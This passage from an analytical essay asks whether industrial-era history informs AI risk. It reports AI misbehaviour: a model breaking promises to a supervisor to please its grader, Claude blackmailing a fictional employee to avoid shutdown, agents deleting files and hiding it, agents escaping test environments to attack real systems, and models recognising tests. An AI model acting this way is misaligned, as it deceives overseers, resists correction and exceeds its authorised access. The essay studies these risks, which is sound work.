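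He chose the label, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

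The government's supporters have a serious argument that an elected president, unlike a software company, answers to voters for the use of the army. Todd Blanche, speaking for the government, insisted that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a product the army depends on. The coup report raises a similar worry, listing company leaders among those most likely to seize power and warning about models that secretly serve their maker.

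But a promise to stay within the law gives limited protection if the law has gaps. The robots Davidson describes, which obey only the commander-in-chief, might be legal, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law. A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that would still work in that case. The court cases were about the designations, and neither side had to show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans or deploy killer robots. The dispute is therefore a disagreement about who should be able to prevent misuse, not an example of misuse or error.

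It also tests one of the coup report's remedies, contracts, which were meant to restrain officials because a government can't alter a supplier's terms on its own. That proved correct in a narrow sense, because Anthropic kept its two exceptions. But the Pentagon could still punish the company and remove its product, and other suppliers now know that the same may happen to them if they refuse. A contract will restrain a government more effectively if all the leading developers insist on the same terms, or if a legislature makes those terms law.

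### Did industry not make rulers weaker?

Industrialization also gave ordinary people power over their rulers, because factories, mines and railways needed large workforces that could stop work together. In April 1893 Belgian workers went on strike for the vote, and within days parliament granted it to all adult men, though some better-off or educated men got extra votes. Britain extended the vote to all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers.

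A coup in Germany failed because of the same dependence. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The army leadership would not fire on the rebels, but the trade unions called a general strike that shut down the capital, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

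This history is evidence that powerful technology doesn't always favour tyrants. But it is little reassurance about AI, because the strikers won by withholding work that Kapp needed. If he had had AI to run the power stations and ministries, he might have ignored them. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. A government funded by revenue from AI could become less accountable for the same reason.

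Leaders' dependence on people was never a complete protection, though. Hitler needed millions of workers and soldiers, and he got them through conviction, reward and fear. Losing this protection would therefore matter less in a dictatorship that already commands obedience than in a democracy whose soldiers and officials would refuse to obey. That may be why the coup report emphasizes the danger to established democracies, even though history alone would suggest they are the safest.

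### How often do governments do this?

Most industrial states never committed genocide, which limits what step 4a can predict. A government is likely to be responsible for any given mass killing, but a given government is unlikely to commit one in any given year. These probabilities are easy to confuse, just as someone who learns that most bank robbers are men might wrongly infer that a given man is likely to be a bank robber.

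A rough calculation shows the difference. If there were about 140 independent countries on average in the second half of the twentieth century, Harff's figure of nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings gives

50 / (55 years × 140 countries) ≈ 0.65 per cent

per country per year. The 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 give

200 / (61 years × 140 countries) ≈ 2.3 per cent.

Both averages combine very different cases. Coups happened mostly in countries that were not robust democracies. All the leading AI developers were American in April 2025, according to Forethought, and the United States has never had a successful coup. One commenter on the Mythos post expects the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries", and the reply suggests that states with weak institutions and few, easily attacked computer systems would be most at risk.

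Defences have also improved. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and an officer who orders a massacre now may face an international trial. AI could add protections, such as models that refuse to help with a coup and alert several independent bodies when someone asks. But soldiers' loyalty to their constitution has protected established democracies well, and it would not protect them from an army of machines. Institutions can also disappear quickly, as the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme did within about three years.

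The last objection is that a few murderous regimes make a small sample. This makes it very hard to predict which leader will commit the next genocide, because the Nazi and Rwandan governments had little in common apart from a murderous ideology and an effective administration. The sample of coups is much larger and supports the claim that people who seize power need others to go along with them. But every coup in it depended on human soldiers and officials, so we cannot use it to estimate how often coups would occur without them.

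## Can a record of machines without goals say anything about machines that have them?

Step 4b of the argument from human perpetrators is the conclusion that history gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Its supporters can point out that no machine turned against its builders in more than a century of mechanised war, but none of those machines had an aim of its own, which it would have needed to do that. Harari makes this point about atom bombs.

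Weapons sometimes killed their own crews. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank the submarine, killing most of the men on board. The torpedo had a steering fault and would have hit anything in its path, so this was an accident and not misalignment.

### Why the estimate should not move

Let M again be the hypothesis that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. Let E now be one particular fact from the industrial record, that no machine pursued an aim of its own against its makers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M once we know E:

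P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / [P(E | M) × P(M) + P(E | not M) × P(not M)]

A machine without aims cannot pursue one, so E was bound to be true. It was certain if misaligned AI is deadly and just as certain if misaligned AI is harmless. Both P(E | M) and P(E | not M) therefore equal 1, and the formula shrinks to

P(M | E) = P(M) / [P(M) + P(not M)] = P(M),

because P(M) and P(not M) add up to 1. The likelihood ratio is also 1, as on the silent reading of step 4b, so any estimate of the danger should stay where it was.

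The only historical premise in this derivation is step 3, that industrial machines had no goals. This is a problem for anyone reassured by step 4b, which step 3 is supposed to support. If step 3 is true, the machines' peaceful behaviour was never in doubt, so it is not evidence about M. Their behaviour would be evidence if some of them did have goals, but then step 3 would be false and the argument would lose a premise.

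A simple model shows how much evidence such machines would have supplied. Suppose that n past machines had aims of their own. If M is true, each had a chance q of turning on its makers, independently of the others, and if M is false, none would have done so. The likelihood ratio for a record without any rebellions is then

(1 − q)^n.

With invented figures of 20 machines and a 10 per cent chance for each, the ratio is about 0.12. A person who had put M at 10 per cent would lower that to about 1.3 per cent. But when n is zero, the ratio is 1 for any q below 100 per cent. Another century of tanks and power looms would not change this, because n would still be zero.

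### Zero events in zero trials

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend Hanley's "rule of three". If none of n patients had a complication, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most about 5 per cent, but can't conclude that it is zero.

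The rule follows from asking how large the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each operation has a risk p, the chance of n clean operations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

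The industrial record includes no machines with aims of their own, so the absence of catastrophes caused by them cannot rule out any level of risk. The usual upper limit on risk is 3 divided by the number of trials, which is undefined when there are no trials. The exact equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, doesn't give a limit either, because when n is zero the left side equals 1 for every p below 100 per cent.

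### A smaller share of a larger danger

The record does bear on misuse, which makes a second mistake possible. An official might read about genocides and coups and decide that she has underestimated what people could do with AI. The figures below are invented for this example and assume that misuse and misalignment catastrophes do not overlap.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe from misuse | 5% | 8% |
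| Chance of a catastrophe from misalignment | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 10% | 13% |
| Misalignment's share of the total | 50% | 38% |

She can now truthfully tell her minister that most of the danger comes from people. If he concludes that misalignment is less dangerous than he had thought, he is mistaking a share for a probability. Misalignment's share of the danger fell from 5/10 to 5/13 only because misuse became more likely. The chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe is still 5 per cent, and the total risk has risen.

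Step 4a makes this mistake easy, because "the dangers to expect from AI are misuse and power concentration" sounds like a ranking. Misuse could rank first whether misalignment is at 0.1 per cent or 30 per cent. The new figures may still be a good reason to spend more on preventing misuse. But it makes sense for the minister to take the money from work on misalignment only if it would prevent more harm elsewhere, and the drop from 50 to 38 per cent doesn't show whether it would.

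### Would a wider class help?

The best defense of step 4b is that n is zero only because the reference class is too narrow. Every new technology differs from the old ones in some way, so a forecaster who demanded an exact match would never have a reference class. She could look instead at technologies that people once feared would escape human control, including two cases in which the feared disaster did not happen. Physicists on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations persuaded them that it would not. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that moved genes between organisms, fearing they might create a new disease.

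Suppose she collects 20 such cases and the technology stayed under control in all of them. The rule of three gives 3/20, or 15 per cent, as the highest risk that still fits the evidence. (Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. The exact figure for 20 is 14 per cent.) Her best guess would be lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula, gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

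This is a real improvement on having no bound, but it depends heavily on what goes into the list.

| Class | Cases | Losses of control | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial machines with aims of their own | 0 | 0 | None |
| Great historical transitions | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| Technologies feared to escape control | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| The same list, with one escape | 20 | 1 | 22% |
| Inventions of every kind | 100 | 0 | 3% |

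Only the row with seven cases comes from a published list, and the counts in the last three rows are invented. The forecaster can lower the bound to 3 per cent by adding bicycles, refrigerators and 78 other inventions to her 20 cases, but this teaches her nothing about AI. A refrigerator could not have escaped human control, so including it as a success repeats the original mistake of counting machines that could not have failed.

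If she keeps only the things that could have escaped, because they moved or multiplied without human help, the list gets shorter and failures start to appear. In 1957 African honeybees escaped from a research apiary in Brazil. Nobody ever recaptured them, and their descendants reached the United States by 1990. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, though neither this nor the bees' escape was a catastrophe.

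The published list with seven entries comes from Makrehchi (2025), *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, and covers writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Makrehchi concludes that all seven eventually became governable and that none was a true break with the past, although he accepts that AI may carry extreme risks. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and after 1492 disease and conquest killed most of the population of the Americas. Institutions eventually absorbed both shocks, but a forecaster interested in catastrophe would probably record two failures out of seven.

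One can just as easily choose a class that makes AI look dangerous. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on many fields for cases in which patterns like those its author fears from artificial superintelligence have already done serious harm. Such a catalogue can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the author chose the cases for their bad outcomes.

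AI can also be compared to institutions instead of machines. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes it as a "social technology" like markets and bureaucracies, which represent a complicated society in simplified form (Sahay, 2026, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*). He developed the idea with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and offers it as an alternative to visions of runaway superintelligence. But social technologies can also do serious harm. Markets crash without anyone wanting them to, and the officials who scheduled the trains to Treblinka worked in a bureaucracy.

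The forecaster also has to decide who was responsible for each failure. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Observers told Booth it was the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject words such as "rogue" and want investigators to look at management's decisions. The National Interest (2026) points out that people had relaxed the models' safety limits, designed the test environment, and supplied the tool that let the models reach the internet.

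This rule is sensible for assigning blame, since courts can hold managers, but not models, responsible for their choices. But it is flawed as a way to count failures. People make every AI system, so a forecaster who attributes each failure to the people behind it will never record a loss of control, however the systems behave. The zero in her table would be true by definition, and the likelihood ratio would again be 1.

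A wider reference class still has some use. Many predictions of runaway technology have been wrong, so people's fear of AI is weak evidence that it is dangerous. But those failed predictions do not rebut a specific argument about how AI systems come to have the wrong aims.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed argument for treating AI like earlier inventions is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The term includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

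They take from history a pattern in how societies adopt inventions, not a base rate for catastrophe. They write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and that forecasters' probabilities are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. So a defender of step 4b who wants a number, such as the 15 per cent bound, cannot get it from their work.

Electric generating stations existed for nearly 40 years before electricity raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, however fast research advances, and they expect hospitals, airlines and other users to demand proof of safety before relying on it. They argue that harm comes mostly from using AI rather than developing it, so people will have many chances to intervene.

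Narayanan and Kapoor describe losing control in two stages. AI systems first become more capable and gain power as a result, and then the powerful systems escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first stage as unstoppable, so they try to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from getting that much power, however capable they become. Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering and computer security. Auditors would inspect a system before and during use, circuit breakers would stop it when it crossed a safety limit, and each system would have access only to what its task required. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that this kind of control, without alignment, "doesn't even seem particularly hard."

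Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system much power, because it would first have to behave well in less important tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

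A harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to act without restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect power grids and other targets in case a dangerous system gets past these checks.

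Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put it in the same group as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on future events, so more observation will not remove the uncertainty.

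### What the normal-technology view assumes

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control without alignment is enough and that governments can give speculative risks a lower priority. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, makes some of the same points with newer evidence. The asteroid illustrates the dispute over speculative risks. A 2 per cent chance of impact led astronomers to point telescopes at it, and they relaxed only when the measurements came in. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI. But that uncertainty doesn't justify acting as though the risk were zero, and the measurements that could resolve it would have to come from AI systems.

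The first disagreement concerns the core of step 4b. Testing a machine on small jobs before trusting it with large ones works well for a steam boiler, because a boiler does not behave differently when an inspector is present. A system with its own aims might behave differently if it could tell a test from real use, since it would have a reason to pass the test whatever it meant to do later. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that developers will catch this by looking inside the system, but the developers' success would depend on how such systems work and how good the inspection tools are, so past success with boilers does not settle the question.

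Using the normal-technology view as historical evidence against misalignment is circular. People kept control of earlier inventions, which did not resist them. That experience applies to AI only if AI will not resist either, or will resist too weakly to matter, and that is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns to apply "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary." Their critics would place the burden of proof on those who claim the similarity, and the industrial record does not settle who should bear it.

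The circle does not affect everything they say. They point out in their guide that the arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) reports that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. That supports the economic argument, but a technology can spread at an ordinary pace and still be hard to control. The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test at the developer, before slow adoption could offer any protection.

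They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, and they wrote that control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. If AI does become much more persuasive than people, their case for easy control will be weaker. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

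Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a note in their guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. By then, according to The National Interest, Anthropic had warned that its models were close to improving themselves without human involvement.

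### Races and late safeguards

The likelihood ratio of 1 applies only to the absence of rebellious machines. The industrial record also contains a great deal about how companies and governments treat dangerous technology, and this can affect an estimate of M indirectly. A catastrophe from misaligned AI requires three things to happen, so its probability is a product:

P(M) = b × d × c

Here b is the chance that somebody builds a seriously misaligned system, d is the chance that people then deploy it or let it get loose, and c is the chance that a catastrophe follows. We can learn almost nothing about b from industrial history, because b depends on how AI systems acquire their aims. We can learn a little more about c, since the record shows how well societies withstand shocks. We can learn the most about d, because it depends largely on what people do when they are in a hurry and have doubts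 about a product, and the record contains many examples of this.

With invented figures of 30 per cent for b, 20 per cent for d and 50 per cent for c, the result is 3 per cent. A reader who raises d to 40 per cent after learning the history of industrial safety gets 6 per cent, while one who already expected companies to cut corners has no reason to change her estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves supply much of the evidence. They say that races in which competitors neglected safety were extremely common, and they list American steamboats, mining, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. Companies could leave the cost of an accident to passengers or workers, who had no good way to judge the danger in advance. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

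Regulation often took a long time. Exploding boilers were killing people on American steamboats by 1816. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852. New York tightened its fire rules for factories after 146 people died at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in 1911. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the federal government could not set safety standards for cars until 1966.

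Nuclear weapons followed a similar course, although the two governments with most of them understood the danger well. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) cites Cold War arms agreements as proof that rivals can regulate a grave threat together. Rivals can do this, but the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Even after that treaty, there were false alarms of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

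There are signs of the same behaviour with AI. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The National Interest asks why companies press ahead with work that they warn could cause human extinction. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems, according to The New York Times. They may have asked the government because no company wants to slow down alone.

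Preparations are also behind. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. They partly blame a federal government that is slow to adapt, and they warn that politicians who delay may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

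Some of the record points the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the careful self-driving car companies did best. Waymo, which has a strong reputation for safety, became the leader. Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mainly hurts the country that owns it.

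These exceptions depend on conditions that misaligned AI may not meet. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody can see which company made it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the platforms caused and regulators have been slow to act. A model that concealed its aims would be more like social media, since its maker could keep selling it without anyone connecting it to the damage. A catastrophe would also spread beyond one country's borders. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies were responsible for much of the worst harm in the industrial era and have the strongest reasons to race.

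Safeguards that came late still worked for steamboats because the early disasters were small. An explosion killed the people on one boat, and inspectors could study the wreck before the next boat sailed. AI may follow the same course. Booth describes the immediate consequences of the attack on Hugging Face as limited, and Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. But regulators would have no earlier, smaller disasters to learn from if a system behaved well until it had enough power to resist.

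## Could a misaligned AI resemble the perpetrators rather than their weapons?

A misaligned AI would have goals, like the people who gave the orders in the industrial era and unlike their machines. If it behaved well until it had enough power to resist, it would resemble the Japanese officers who guarded a railway in Manchuria until September 1931 and then used their troops to conquer the region. We may therefore learn something about misalignment from the era's wars and genocides, because they show what agents with harmful aims do once they have great power.

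This rival comparison likens a misaligned AI to Heinrich Himmler rather than to the trains that ran to Treblinka. It holds only if AI systems act on aims that nobody gave them and become powerful enough for those aims to matter. Researchers gathered a good deal of evidence on the first condition in 2026, but the second is still mostly a forecast.

### A country of geniuses

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They think fast enough to take ten steps for every one anyone else takes. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

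The figures come from his forecast of AI. The computers used to train a model can then run millions of copies of it, and he expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work alone on separate tasks for weeks, or work together, and they could use anything a person can use through a computer.

The adviser's first worry is what the country wants. Amodei writes that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and that people once had the same fear about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The next two worries assume that the country is obedient. Terrorists might hire some of its people as mercenaries, or a dictator might own the whole country and use it to dominate other countries. The thought experiment therefore covers both misalignment, in which the geniuses are perpetrators with a harmful aim of their own, and misuse, in which they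 are an army serving someone else's.

Amodei argues that AI could act in the physical world despite having no body, because it could take over existing robots or design new ones, and because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Hitler's rule supports the second point, since most of the men who carried out his orders had never met him.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022). She doubts that individual intelligence brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across an ocean because he benefits from what millions of others have learned and built. The atomic bomb project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann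 working on it.

This is a good reason to doubt that one machine slightly cleverer than a person could overpower humanity. It is a weaker reply to Amodei, who imagines as many AI copies as a large state has people. But their number matters only if they cooperate on something their owners did not ask for.

### Pleasing the grader

AI systems can learn unintended aims because developers reward what a system does and cannot directly reward its reasons. In one case, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead.

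Developers train today's leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn from this to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so good performance in those cases doesn't show which one the model has learned.

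Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain habit and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

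gap = R(grader wants the habit, users don't) − R(users want the habit, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of answers that show the habit. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers needed the grader and users to disagree because a model that believed only that the grader liked a habit might conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it to please them. Most of the habits were harmless programming style choices, such as using single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the team built models that deliberately favoured the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

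Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict did not involve the grader, such as one between users and an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

The most worrying result comes from a test in which the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish a task. Here the documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

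| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on whether it believed honesty would score well. This is misalignment, because OpenAI had not meant to teach it to behave this way.

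These were unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also cannot tell from their method whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. That difference matters a great deal for the comparison with perpetrators, because an officer who flatters his superiors may only want a promotion, or he may want command of troops for a plot.

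### Cheating and escaping tests

Newer models also take shortcuts that their users would not want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company put each model through 25 scenarios and ran every variant five times. Gray Swan defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

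| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, so capable models do not all cheat to the same degree. How developers train their models probably explains much of the difference. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. But more capable models were not more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the institute's researchers blamed training methods. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

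A low rate is less reassuring if the model detected that it was being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise a test it has never seen. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' study detected that they were being tested and chose the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond their test environments and attacked real computer systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers had asked these agents only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. A wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something to conceal it. The catalogue shows that such behaviour happens outside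 specially designed experiments, but we can't use it to estimate how often, because nobody has counted the times agents did as they were told.

### How far is this from a wish for power?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to their test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). That goal is very different from wanting to rule people. An agent that cheats to finish a task has no obvious use for power once the task is over.

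These systems resemble the local officials whose false harvest reports worsened the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 more than they resemble Hitler. Those officials only wanted to satisfy their superiors. So an AI could do great harm without wanting power, if people relied on it for something important enough.

Some laboratory results look closer to such a wish. In one experiment Amodei describes, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the switch. Models from other leading developers often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei attributes this to Claude having decided it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling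 Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them find flaws in the tasks.

Critics object that experiments like these entrap the model. Amodei answers that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. His answer is convincing for the cheating experiment, but the blackmail is harder to interpret because it took place in an invented office and doesn't show how often a model would resist being shut down in a real one.

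In theory, even an AI with modest aims might seek power if it were capable enough, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Amodei thinks this argument may justify concern but not certainty, partly because it assumes an AI with one narrow goal, while real models have many humanlike motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for resources as one that wants only paperclips (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

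Grace has a better objection, which is that taking over the world requires a lot of effort. She would like a good romance, and ruling the universe might help her find one, but it would take so much work that the idea is laughable. An AI with ordinary goals might also decide that a takeover wasn't worth the effort. Its decision would depend on how hard a takeover was for that particular system, so stronger defences could make even a badly misaligned AI less dangerous.

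### Organisations with aims of their own

States, political movements and companies already pursue aims that no single member chose. Japan kept fighting in China under one prime minister after another. The guards on the Helmbrechts death march kept killing Jewish prisoners even after an order to stop. Their motives may have come from the regime's teaching, their existing beliefs or both, but a new order was not enough to change their behaviour. People who worry about misaligned AI fear that a system could similarly learn an aim in training and keep it when its developers want something else.

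Companies are the hardest case for this comparison, because most are powerful and fairly harmless. Grace makes this point by replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument for catastrophic AI risk. Corporations are goal-directed, since firms that pursue profit effectively tend to do well. Their goals differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. If the original argument were sound, she says, we should expect corporations to take control of the future from us. Corporations cause problems, but hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity.

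Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be clever enough, or may be too divided to pursue one goal. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences has to include them in the argument about AI, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. This is a fair demand. For AI, it raises the question of how long a misaligned system would need people who might refuse to help it, which experiments and engineering could help to settle.

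The history of the English East India Company gives some support to the reply about people. The company was a trading firm, but by the early nineteenth century it had a private army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Its directors in London often opposed the expensive wars that their officials started. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British parliament took away its territories. The company depended on soldiers who could turn against it, and it was subject to a stronger government.

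A stronger outside authority may matter more as a restraint than members who can refuse. Governments do not allow companies to own nuclear weapons, and they can send in the police to enforce the law. Governments have no such authority above them, and they were behind most of the killing in the industrial record, although they too consist of people who can refuse. The refusals in Reserve Police Battalion 101 did not stop its massacres. So how far the good behaviour of companies should reassure us about a very powerful AI may depend on whether the AI would have a stronger authority above it, as a company does, or none, like a great power.

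Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work deals with Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They also think current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace considers the danger a reasonable concern but does not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

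### How an AI would differ from a human perpetrator

The people who ordered the industrial era's massacres inherited drives from evolution, including desires for status and revenge. An AI has no such ancestry, so it is a mistake to assume that it would want to dominate anyone merely because powerful people often do. But Amodei says that models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the human writing they are trained on. He worries that some of these characters could be paranoid or power-hungry, and that stories about rebellious machines might shape how a model expects to behave. Developers can also use this process for good. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution that describes the character it should have.

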